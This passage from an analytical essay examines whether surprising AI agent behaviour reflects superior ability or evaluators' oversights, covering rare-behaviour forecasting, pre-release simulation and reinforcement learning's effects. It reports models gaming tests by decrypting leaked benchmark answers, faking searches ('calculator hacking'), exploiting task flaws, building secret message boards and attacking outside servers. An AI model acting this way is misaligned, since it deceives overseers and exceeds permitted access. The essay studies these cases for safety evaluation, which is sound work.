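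Model observers had a similar problem in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tested explanations of unusual behaviour and mistakes. Five observers, from a small open model to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, tried to predict how a model would respond to altered prompts. The ordinary explanations didn't help any of them. Models trained to explain themselves made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. These claims helped the weaker observers but misled the stronger ones.

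People have made many more predictions about where models will succeed than about what they will do next. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 examples of how people changed their expectations about a model's answer to one question after seeing it get another right or wrong. People revised their expectations in consistent ways, but these didn't always match the models' actual abilities. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to trust them with. These results support the view that a model's success is hard to foresee, but they don't show whether people could have predicted how the models would go about a task.

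### The forecasts that are missing

Other forecasting research predicts totals and averages, which can be accurate even when no one can predict an agent's next action. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) extrapolated agents' benchmark scores from earlier models' release dates and performance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimated how often a model would choose a harmful option across many more questions than the researchers had tested, and its estimates were accurate on a small set of multiple-choice questions.

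The most important missing evidence is human experts' forecasts of what the strongest current agents will do. None of these studies asked an experienced programmer to predict a frontier agent's next action from the same files and error messages, or asked a mathematician to list the methods such an agent might try. The observers were language models or volunteers, and some of the agents they predicted were weak. Qwen3-4B, for example, completed only about a quarter of its tasks. An expert's failure to predict an agent that usually succeeds would be much better evidence of Vingean unpredictability than GPT-4.1-mini's failure to guess a button's number.

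Researchers would also need to estimate the best accuracy any observer could achieve. If an agent picks at random between two equally good searches, even a perfect observer will be wrong half the time. Researchers could estimate this limit by returning the agent to the same point many times, letting it reason again from there, and recording how often it makes each choice. They would also need judges to decide which differently worded actions count as the same, preferably before anyone knew which action the agent had taken.

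## Whether a surprise shows the agent's ability or the evaluators' oversight

An observer can fail to predict an action for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent's ability. If a homeowner forgets that the cellar door is unlocked, a burglar who comes in that way will surprise him even if the burglar is no cleverer than he is. Accounts of strange behaviour by agents often show that an action surprised the evaluators, but not whether they would have predicted it with a better description of the test or more time to think. Evaluator surprise, which comes from what the evaluators overlooked or did not know, isn't evidence of Vingean unpredictability.

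### Where surprises come from

Surprises have at least six sources, which differ in what would have made the action easier to predict:

| Source of the surprise | What would have helped the observer |
|---|---|
| Nobody asked beforehand what the agent might do | Asking |
| The environment allowed something its builders did not know about | An accurate description of the environment |
| The agent had information the observer lacked | The same information |
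| There were so many runs that a rare action was bound to appear | The action's rate and the number of runs |
| The agent searched where people seldom look | Searching there too |
| The agent worked out something the observer could not | Greater ability |

Only the last row is Vingean, but a surprise can have several sources. Suppose an agent repairing a program finds the test answers in a folder that the builders left there by mistake, and copies them in one run out of 500. The builders had forgotten the folder, nobody had asked whether the agent would look for one, and a small trial would probably have missed the behaviour. The agent could do all this without being a better programmer than the builders. But if reading the answers required breaking a cipher that the builders couldn't break, knowing about the folder would not have been enough to predict the copying, and the agent's ability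 would be part of the explanation.

It is also hard to separate an agent's ability from its information when it acquires that information during the run. The agent might read a manual that the observer could have read too, but it might instead infer an unpublished fact from evidence they both have, which the observer may be unable to do. For a fair comparison, the observer should therefore also have the same opportunity to explore.

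### Searching where people seldom look

*Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) defines an agent as cognitively uncontainable when people can't hold all of its possible strategies in their minds. In Vingean unpredictability, they can't do so because the agent is smarter than they are. But an agent might also be uncontainable because it searches a part of a complicated domain that people find hard to handle, "while still being dumber or less competent overall than a human". Yudkowsky thinks that most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things are of this second kind.

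For example, a program that tries millions of random bridge designs in a simulator might produce one with a beam of zero thickness, which the simulator treats as weighing nothing but still carrying a load. An engineer would probably not have tried this, because she was thinking about bridges, not about mistakes in the simulator. She can explain the result as soon as she sees it, and she is still much better than the program at designing bridges.

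In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of AI systems surprising the researchers who worked on them. They trace many of these surprises to a difference between what designers want and what they ask for. A cleaning robot that earns points for reducing visible clutter could hide things in the wrong cupboards. A child told to tidy up could do the same, and that would not show that the child was more capable than the parents.

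The bridge program is more capable than the engineer at one narrow task, finding flaws in that simulator. But if the task is defined narrowly enough, any surprising success would count as superior ability. Researchers could avoid this circularity by choosing the domain before the run, such as structural engineering or network security, and comparing the agent with the observer on other tasks in it.

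The opposite mistake is to think of the domain too narrowly when predicting what an agent will do. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board but knows that it won't knock the board over. He adds that every computer is part of the real world, so an agent's options may extend beyond the game its observers have in mind. If evaluators consider only the program that an agent is supposed to break into, an attack on another company's servers will surprise them even if they are as good at hacking as the agent.

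Even a plan that nobody understands doesn't have to come from a more capable mind. Yudkowsky calls an agent strongly uncontainable if it uses facts that people don't know to form plans they couldn't recognise as good ones. He imagines showing someone in the 11th century a sketch of an air conditioner. That person could understand cooling a house with river water, but not why the machine would work. They would lack several centuries of physics and engineering, which modern owners of air conditioners didn't work out for themselves either.

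### Rare actions in thousands of runs

The number of runs can make an action unsurprising even if it is very unlikely in any one of them. If pᵢ is the chance that an agent takes some action in run i, and the runs are independent, the chance that the action appears at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

An action with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in each run has about a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.999^5000) of happening at least once in 5,000 runs. Evaluators who had tried the agent only 100 times would have had a 9.5% chance of seeing it. The action carries about 10 bits of surprise if it happens in a run the observer picked beforehand, but only about 0.01 bits if it happens somewhere among the 5,000. Evaluators who read only the run that triggered an alarm can easily confuse these two cases.

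The calculation explains why the action appeared, but doesn't show whether it was any good. A brilliant idea might also occur only once in 1,000 runs. The assumption of independence fails when agents can communicate, as those that attacked Hugging Face could. Then a rare idea that occurs to one of them can spread to the rest.

Evaluators can reduce this kind of surprise by estimating how often an action will occur. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that a model's reply to each question in a small set would show a given behaviour. Larger sets usually include some questions that are more likely to produce the behaviour, and the researchers found that the highest probabilities rise fairly regularly as the set grows. If these probabilities are written as powers of ten, the exponents shrink toward zero by roughly the same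 factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold.

Suppose the worst question in 100 has a probability of 10⁻³ and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻². The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in questions, the worst question in 10,000 should have a probability of about 10^−1.33, or 4.6%, and the worst in 100,000 about 13%.

Jones and colleagues used 900 samples to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is useful, but a tenfold error can matter a great deal. If an action occurs once in 10,000 runs on average, rather than once in 1,000, it has only a 39% chance of appearing in 5,000 runs. The method also depends on later questions resembling the ones the researchers tested.

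*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives a way to estimate how often a model gives a harmful reply to a single question. Researchers alter the model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, then correct for the alteration. If the altered model gives harmful replies 10% of the time, and each is 1,000 times as likely as in the original model, then 500 samples will contain about 50 harmful replies, which implies an original rate of 1 in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model, the researchers would have had about a 95% chance of seeing no harmful replies.

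Another approach divides a rare event into stages. If a tenth of prompts produce a long reply, a tenth of those produce a very long one, and a tenth of those produce an extremely long one, the extreme reply has a probability of 1 in 1,000. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this idea to estimate, with as few as 200 tests, how often models produce excessively long or repetitive text. Their estimates changed substantially with how they generated the prompts, and they warn against reading the estimates as rates in ordinary use.

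This works for length because replies can be longer or shorter. But Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) point out in *PosteriorBench* that an agent either tries to hack a website or doesn't, so there may be no intermediate stages to measure. They collected a billion replies from a small Qwen model and tested ways of producing realistic examples of its rare behaviours. No method was both efficient and faithful to the model's real behaviour. Instructing the model to show the behaviour took little effort but gave unrepresentative examples, and training it on genuine examples required finding enough of them first.

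All these methods require someone to name the behaviour beforehand. Evaluators who never imagine that agents might build a secret message board can't estimate how often agents would build one.

### Predicting behaviour before release

OpenAI has tried to forecast how often a new model will misbehave while also looking for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply from each and had an unreleased model write a new one. Other models then graded the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool, and looked for kinds not on the list.

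OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the corresponding results from real use, though the forecasts included a change they had made to the method after the model's release. They also applied the method to earlier releases. The simulation correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where it changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that caused trouble before, was right in 7. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

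A simpler forecast, that every rate would stay the same as in the previous model, did about as well overall for GPT-5.4 as the simulation. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Among the 11 kinds whose rates had changed substantially, it was closer for 8. Much of the predictability therefore came from successive models behaving alike.

The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that if the two had matched perfectly, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The surprise therefore came mainly from the evaluators' inaccurate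 simulation, not from the model's ability.

Calculator hacking was also the only new kind of misalignment that OpenAI knew of in the ChatGPT conversations it studied. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and OpenAI found afterwards that its method would have caught it before release. That result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

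Agents are harder to simulate because their tools depend on files and websites that keep changing. Williams and colleagues used another language model to imitate the tools, drawing on about 120,000 runs by OpenAI staff. They gave this model the original run, a copy of the code, records of earlier tool calls and read-only access to some network services. With these aids, a judge comparing a real run with a simulated one mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without them, the rate was 11.6%.

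The original run is less helpful when the new agent takes a very different path from the old one, which is when a forecast would be most valuable. A simulated tool may also fail to reproduce a weakness that nobody knows about. For example, it may report a failed connection where an agent on the real network would have found an open route to another company's servers.

### Tests for a genuine Vingean surprise

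The most direct test is to give an expert a complete description of the environment before anyone runs the agent, and ask which strategies it might use. The description should include what the agent can access, what the scorer checks and any flaws the builders discover later. The expert should also assign probabilities, because a very long list can include almost anything. If the expert lists 50 strategies and considers them equally likely, the one the agent chooses still carries 5.6 bits of surprise.

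Researchers can also check whether a weaker model proposes the same strategy. If a model that is clearly less capable than the observer finds it, the observer's failure to think of it doesn't show that it was beyond him. A weaker model's failure to find it is weaker evidence, since the model may know of a strategy but not use it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that leading models exploit flaws in their tasks at different rates, with Claude models doing so least often. It would therefore be better to give the weaker model many attempts, and to ask it to list possible strategies as well as watching what it does.

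Hindsight bias can mislead anyone who judges a surprising strategy by whether it looks obvious afterwards. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how well they could have predicted it. AlphaGo's Move 37 is an example. David Silver of DeepMind recalls, in an interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, that Go players learned to make that kind of move only on the third or fourth line, and AlphaGo made it on the fifth. Silver says players now find it reasonable and that "it's part of Go knowledge now". Someone who judged the move only by how it looks to today's players might conclude that earlier players could have found it.

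Researchers can measure hindsight bias by showing a strategy to one group of experts and asking whether they would have thought of it, then asking a similar group that hasn't seen it to list possible strategies. If 70% of the first group say yes but only 10% of the second group list the strategy, the 10% is the figure to trust. Without the second group, the fact that a strategy seems obvious is only weak evidence that the evaluators overlooked something they could have predicted.

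The surprising action must also have served the agent's goal better than the expected one would have, which is the third condition for Vingean unpredictability. This isn't enough by itself, because using the cellar door also served the burglar's goal better than trying the locked front door would have. An action is a strong candidate for a Vingean surprise only if it works better than the expected one and an informed expert still fails to list it.

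### The tests on three cases

Three of the best-documented surprises are Claude Opus 4.5's cabin upgrade, Claude Opus 4.6's decryption of test answers and GPT-6 Astra's proof about colouring networks (problem 74 in the Erdős set). Nobody designed them to answer these questions, so several entries below are judgements:

| | Cabin upgrade | Decrypted answers | Problem 74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would an informed expert have listed it? | Very probably | Probably | Apparently not |
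| Does a weaker model find it? | No published count | Unclear | The four other models failed |
| Does it look obvious afterwards? | Yes | Mostly | Not tested |
| Did it serve the goal better? | For the customer, not the airline | Slightly | Yes |

The cabin upgrade looks like an oversight by the test's designers. Both of the rules the agent combined were in the written policy, so an experienced airline employee looking for a way to change the flight would probably have found the same solution. Anthropic describes it as a better solution for the user, which is a reason to call the agent helpful but doesn't show that the agent could do something the designers couldn't.

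The decryption required more skill. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.6 checked 122 questions from another benchmark before ruling it out, found the encryption method and password in public code, and looked for a second copy of the file when its web tool couldn't read the first. This took persistence, but a competent programmer could have done each step. An expert who knew that the password was public and that the agent could run code would have had most of the information needed to predict the agent's approach.

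Claude Sonnet 4.6, the weaker model, scored nearly ten points lower than Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp when each worked as a single agent. In the multi-agent version, an improved check found 11 unintended solutions by each model. When Anthropic reran those problems without the leaked material, Sonnet still solved 5 and Opus solved 8. The shortcuts therefore appear to have helped Sonnet more, but with only 11 problems each, the difference could easily be due to chance. Some of the unintended solutions may also have relied on answers that someone had published unencrypted, so it is unclear whether Sonnet decrypted anything.

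Problem 74 is the best candidate for a real gap in ability. The problem is fully specified, so there were no hidden permissions for mathematicians to overlook. Erdős and his colleagues suspected the opposite answer, so anyone trying to prove their suspicion would have been looking for something that doesn't exist. Astra's surprising approach led to a valid proof in all six recorded attempts.

But it is unclear how hard people had tried. If only a few specialists had spent a few weeks on the problem, Astra may have succeeded because it looked where few people had. The other models' failures are also limited evidence, because each had only one attempt. If each had a 30% chance of success and their results were independent, all four would fail 24% of the time. To reach a firmer verdict, evaluators would have to give specialists the problem, with enough time and money for a serious attempt, before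 showing them the proof.

### Whether repeated oversight is evidence of a gap

Calling every surprise an oversight can hide evidence of the agent's ability. An amateur who loses to Deep Blue could say that he merely overlooked the winning reply, and in a sense he would be right, because he could see the whole board. But if he keeps overlooking such replies however carefully he looks, that is evidence that Deep Blue is the better player. The same argument applies to competent evaluators who keep missing agents' strategies after others have warned them.

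Some evidence supports this reply. Anthropic was already looking for unintended solutions on BrowseComp but missed some that its improved check later found. Ajeya Cotra misjudged the agents' aims in the Hugging Face attack even though she knew the attack had happened. Xun and colleagues cite cases where agents tried to hack government websites while doing ordinary data-retrieval tasks.

However, evaluators have a harder job than the amateur, because they must anticipate every route while an agent needs to find only one. Suppose a test has 40 weak points and the evaluators have an independent 95% chance of noticing each one. They will notice all 40 only about 13% of the time, and thousands of runs have a good chance of exposing whatever they missed. Evaluators could therefore be as capable as the agent and still be surprised repeatedly.

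The accounts that Dharna and colleagues collected weaken the inference further. Their work follows an earlier collection of surprises from evolutionary algorithms, which find solutions by repeatedly varying and selecting candidates. These algorithms kept surprising expert researchers without being more capable than them overall. If repeated surprises are 95% likely when there is a gap in ability and 80% likely when there isn't, observing them multiplies the odds of a gap by only about 1.2.

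The evaluators' next attempts to block a strategy are more informative than the surprise itself. When Anthropic reworded the airline's policy, the model stopped using the loophole, as one would expect if the wording was the problem. If the problem were a gap in ability, new models would keep finding kinds of strategies that the evaluators had not listed, even after the evaluators had blocked many others and had full knowledge of the environment and plenty of time to search it.

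Evaluators could use older models to help with that search, but the observer would then be the people and the models together. If a team can predict a new agent only with such help, the agent is predictable to people and models working together, but it could still be unpredictable in Vinge's sense to the same people working alone.

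## Whether reinforcement learning takes agents beyond human patterns

An observer can predict what a model that imitates people will do by asking what a skilled person would do. This method is less reliable after reinforcement learning, which scores results rather than resemblance to people and can therefore strengthen a strategy that no person would use. Developers have also been using much more reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI used more than ten times as much computing power on it for its o3 model as for the earlier o1. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives models new strategies or mainly makes them use existing ones more often.

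### How training strengthens what works

In a common version of the method, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and a program marks each one 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The software then calculates an "advantage" for each attempt:

advantage = (mark − average mark) ÷ standard deviation of the marks

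Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average mark is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The advantage doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer, so a textbook method and a bizarre one both get 1.73 if they work.

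The same formula explains why a model has to use a strategy by chance before training can strengthen it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if all eight attempts at a problem fail, every mark equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

How much this limits training depends on the number of attempts. A strategy that appears once in 10,000 attempts has less than a 0.1% chance of appearing in eight attempts at one problem. But if the strategy works on many problems, a training run of 800,000 attempts will include it about 80 times, and each success makes it more likely to appear again. A strategy that the starting model would use once in a trillion attempts will probably never appear.

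### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

Developers often add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the starting one. Let π₀(a) be the starting model's probability of using strategy a, π(a) the trained model's probability, and r(a) the strategy's average reward. Training then tries to maximise

Σ π(a) r(a) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the expected reward. In the second, KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) over the strategies the trained model uses. It measures how much more surprised an observer would be if he relied on the starting model's probabilities instead of the trained model's. The penalty therefore grows as the trained model becomes harder to predict from the starting model, and β sets its strength.

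*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a short proof that the best solution is

π(a) = π₀(a) × exp(r(a)/β) ÷ Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose an agent that repairs programs starts out using the usual method 99.9% of the time, and that method works half the time. The other 0.1% of the time it uses a strange method that works 90% of the time. The formula gives these results:

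| Penalty (β) | Share of the strange method after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15% |
| 0.1 | 5.2% |
| 0.05 | 75% |
| 0.01 | Almost 100% |

If the strange method's share had started at one in a million, it would have been about 0.3% after training with a penalty of 0.05. If the starting model had never used the method, its share would have stayed at zero however small the penalty was.

Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the penalised objective as an update on evidence, with the starting model as the initial beliefs and the reward as the evidence. This is close to the persona account of training. But the example shows that an update can leave an agent with a strategy that was very unlikely at the start, so viewing training as an update doesn't by itself show that the agent is predictable.

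Many researchers leave the penalty out. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al., 2026) reports that even without it, a model that learns from its own attempts tends to find the solution to a new task that is closest to its starting point. This favours familiar methods when several work equally well, but it is less reassuring when a strange method works better.

### The case that training breaks the human pattern

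In *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, written around the end of 2024, Brandes argues that models trained purely on text are relatively safe because they mimic human writing. They are under only weak pressure to exceed human ability, they have no reason to plan ahead, and people can read their reasoning. Brandes argues that reinforcement learning removes each of these protections. It rewards planning, and it rewards a chain of thought for its result, so steps that look logical might carry hidden information that helps solve the problem. Human ability is also no longer a natural stopping point, because the training rewards solving problems rather than sounding like a person.

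Developers accept part of this argument. The AI researcher Jason Wei explains in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning* that imitation is useful until a model succeeds at least some of the time. After that, developers generally prefer to train it on its own attempts, because its strengths "are different from humans".

A LessWrong post of April 2026, *how does reinforcement learning affect models*, proposes that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on how much is applied. In its example, a model has learned to predict the rude Larry, the careful Bob and the clever, honest Alice. Weak reinforcement learning might only make the model write more like Alice, but strong reinforcement learning would favour whatever earned reward, even if none of the three would do it. As evidence, the post claims that chains of thought become less readable with enough training, but it cites no measurements.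 It leaves open at what point the change happens and how anyone could detect it.

GPT-6 Astra's compressed reasoning fits that claim, but a model's notes can be unreadable even when its plan is one a human might use, just as a doctor's shorthand about a routine treatment may baffle a patient. Brandes's argument shows that training no longer favours human methods, but not that better non-human methods exist or that the model will find them.

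Training can also produce strange behaviour that has little to do with ability. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company watched for unexpected habits while training a programming agent. The agent began leaving long chains of thought in code comments, or using none of its tools except the terminal. Cursor also avoids dividing by the standard deviation when it calculates advantages, because when every attempt is correct, that division can turn a trivial difference in behaviour into a large advantage. Such habits might surprise a programmer, but they give no reason to expect better results, so they don't meet the third condition for Vingean unpredictability.

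### Learning without human examples

Brandes's prediction fits game-playing programs best. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, without studying human games, and AlphaZero extended the method to chess. Nothing in their training rewarded playing like people, so human habits could help an observer predict their moves only where those habits were good.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why language models are different. The first is the number of options. A Go player chooses among at most 361 points, and every game has a winner, so even two beginners playing at random get useful feedback. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of pieces of text at each step, and a random string of several hundred pieces will almost never solve a mathematics problem.

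The second reason is that pretraining limits what the model tries. It makes useful attempts likely enough for the model to learn from them, but attempts that depart far from what the model learned in pretraining are usually nonsense, so they fail, and reinforcement learning makes them even less likely.

The original AlphaGo is an intermediate case, because it learned from human games before it played against itself. Its move 37 shows that a program that starts from human games doesn't always stay within human habits. But AlphaGo also searched ahead before each move, so training alone may not explain the choice.

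### Comparing models over many attempts

Yue and colleagues tested whether training adds solutions or makes existing ones more likely by giving trained models and their starting models many attempts at the same problems. They used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that it solves with probability p on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

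If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, its pass@1 on that problem is 1%, but its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, is 92%. If training only increases the likelihood of solutions the model can already produce, it should raise pass@1 substantially but barely raise pass@256.

The main comparisons tested Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and questions about images, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the starting models caught up and usually overtook them with more. In one long training run, the success rate on the training problems rose from 9.9% to 42.5% with one attempt (pass@1) but fell from 67.2% to 64.3% with 256 attempts (pass@256). On similar problems outside the training set, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3% and pass@256 fell from 69.1% to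 63.9%.

Yue and colleagues also looked at which problems each model solved. On one set of 30 competition problems, a trained model solved 19, and its starting model solved those 19 and four more. To check for lucky guesses, they read the reasoning behind the starting model's correct answers to 25 school-level problems that it rarely solved. For 24 of them, it had produced at least one valid solution.

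Pass@256 didn't fall with every training method. Of the six compared, Reinforce++ left it about half a point above the starting model's on all three sets of problems. That difference is too small to show much, but it suggests that the narrowing depends partly on the method.

Another of their tests measured predictability more directly. They used the starting model's probabilities to calculate how surprising the trained model's answers were, and found them about as predictable as the answers the starting model was most likely to write. This test covered only two problems, with 16 answers from each model.

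Training can make an agent much harder to predict from what people usually do, even if it never adds a solution. A solution that turns up somewhere in hundreds of attempts can still be hard to foresee, just as an amateur chess player can list every legal move but can't tell which one wins. If the starting model uses a method once in 256 attempts and the trained model nearly always uses it, an observer who relies on the starting model's probabilities will have 8 bits of surprise the first time the trained model uses it.

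### Longer training, larger models and agents

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a falling pass@256 can hide new abilities. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 is already almost 100%. Further training on that problem can't improve the measure, but it can concentrate the model on fewer solutions and make it lose solutions to other problems.

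Their results with a model of 7 billion parameters fit this explanation. Some problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but a larger number stopped being solvable. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training problems, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

When Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, its pass@256 rose above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks. This was possible because they scored each failure −1 instead of comparing attempts with one another. Training could then make failed approaches less likely, and others more likely, even on problems the model always failed. A model can therefore move away from its usual methods before it has found a better one.

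In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues picked 20 problems at or just beyond a model's limit, trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions, and then used reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The models' new approaches probably came from the teacher, so an observer who knew the teacher's methods might have foreseen them.

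*Select and Improve* (2026) found that training could extend a skill the model had already begun to learn. After seeing worked examples with two linked parts, a model learned to solve problems with three to five. Without those examples it didn't improve, even though it could solve each part separately. This difference is easy to miss if you ask only what a competent person would do, but someone who knew which examples the model had seen could have predicted it.

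The closest test for agents is *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026). The questions required two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts at each question and up to five rounds of searching, the agent solved 77 of 100 questions before training and 81 after. It gained five questions and lost one. But its success rate on a single attempt fell slightly, from 36.3% to 33.5%.

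Zhai and colleagues interpret this as evidence that training expanded what the agent can do. The evidence is weak, because if gains and losses were equally likely, six changes would split at least this unevenly about 22% of the time. The starting agent may also have been able to answer a question it failed 64 times, since an agent with a 1% success rate would fail all 64 attempts 53% of the time. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training mostly shifted the agent towards strategies it already had. The trained agent's reasoning was harder for the starting model to predict than its searches were, at about 1.6 bits per piece of text compared with just over 1.

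Larger training runs give some support to the optimistic side. Cursor trained its programming agent from a model with 1.04 trillion parameters, using each training problem only once. Both the average score and the best score over several attempts rose during training. Cursor presents this as evidence against the view that training only makes a model favor solutions it could already produce. However, Cursor ran the evaluations itself, and solving more problems doesn't show whether a programmer would have expected the solutions.

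The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that longer training extended the range of problems models could solve in some difficult programming tasks, but that the gains levelled off in others. It attributes much of the disagreement to how well the starting model already suited the task. In November, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) again supported the sceptical view, concluding that training had changed what a model wrote but not how it internally represented arithmetic errors. These findings could all be true, because a model can become able to solve new problems in one area while only becoming more reliable in another.

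Average performance may stay predictable even when a model's methods don't. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* found that curves fitted to early training closely matched the final scores. This resembles the second condition, but only for a model's average score, not the outcome of any particular run.

### Less variety, but more familiar habits

Training often makes a model's outputs less varied. If two methods work equally well but the model uses one slightly more often, that one is rewarded more often and becomes more common still. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this pressure to the goal of maximising expected reward, and notes that the penalty for drifting from the original model counteracts the pressure without removing it. If training fully optimised the penalised objective, two equally rewarded methods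 would keep their original proportions, but a very small penalty may have little effect in practice. In one of Yue and colleagues' tests, a penalty of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

They also measured entropy, the model's average uncertainty about the next piece of text. With the same sampling settings, entropy on one set of competition problems fell from 0.47 before training to 0.22 after. Raising the trained model's randomness until the entropies matched didn't close the gap in pass@k, so the loss of randomness explains only part of the narrowing.

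Reinforcement learning can make an agent easier to predict for an observer who has seen its past runs, but harder to predict for one who relies on knowledge of human behaviour. Suppose programmers repair a certain fault by method A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. An observer who knows these frequencies has an average surprise of 1.49 bits when predicting programmers. Training then produces an agent that uses C 95% of the time, A 3% and B 2%. An observer who has seen enough of the agent's runs to know its frequencies averages 0.33 bits, while one who expects it to behave like a typical programmer averages 2.27 bits.

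Reinforcement learning doesn't always reduce variety. In Zhai and colleagues' experiment, the starting agent used an average of 40.1 different search sequences per question over 64 attempts, and the agent trained by reinforcement learning used 45.5. An agent trained to imitate expert demonstrations used only 14.7. Imitating one narrow source can therefore reduce variety more than reinforcement learning does, and an observer who knew the demonstrations could predict the resulting agent's behavior especially well.

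### Which observer each result concerns

Pass@k is relevant to an observer who can run the starting model hundreds of times and check the results. If one of those attempts contains the trained model's solution, a weaker model has found it too, which counts against calling the solution a Vingean surprise. But the observer still needs to recognise the solution, which is easy when he has the answer to a mathematics problem and much harder when he has to judge a business plan whose results will take a year to appear.

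The measurements of surprise per piece of text concern an observer who predicts what comes next after reading everything the model has written so far, including its chain of thought, rather than one who forecasts the run from the task alone. The results on variety mostly concern an observer who has many of the agent's past runs. Those runs are less helpful when the agent meets an unfamiliar kind of task.

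Brandes's argument is about a person who knows the subject but has no such records. None of these studies asked people to forecast a trained model's methods, so they cannot confirm or refute the argument. Researchers could test it by saving copies of an agent at several stages of training and asking experienced programmers to estimate how often each copy will use each method. If the later copies surprise the programmers more often, and the surprising methods also work better than they expected, training will have moved the agent towards Vingean unpredictability for those programmers. If the surprises are mostly habits like writing long chains of thought in code comments, the test will show only that training made the agent strange.
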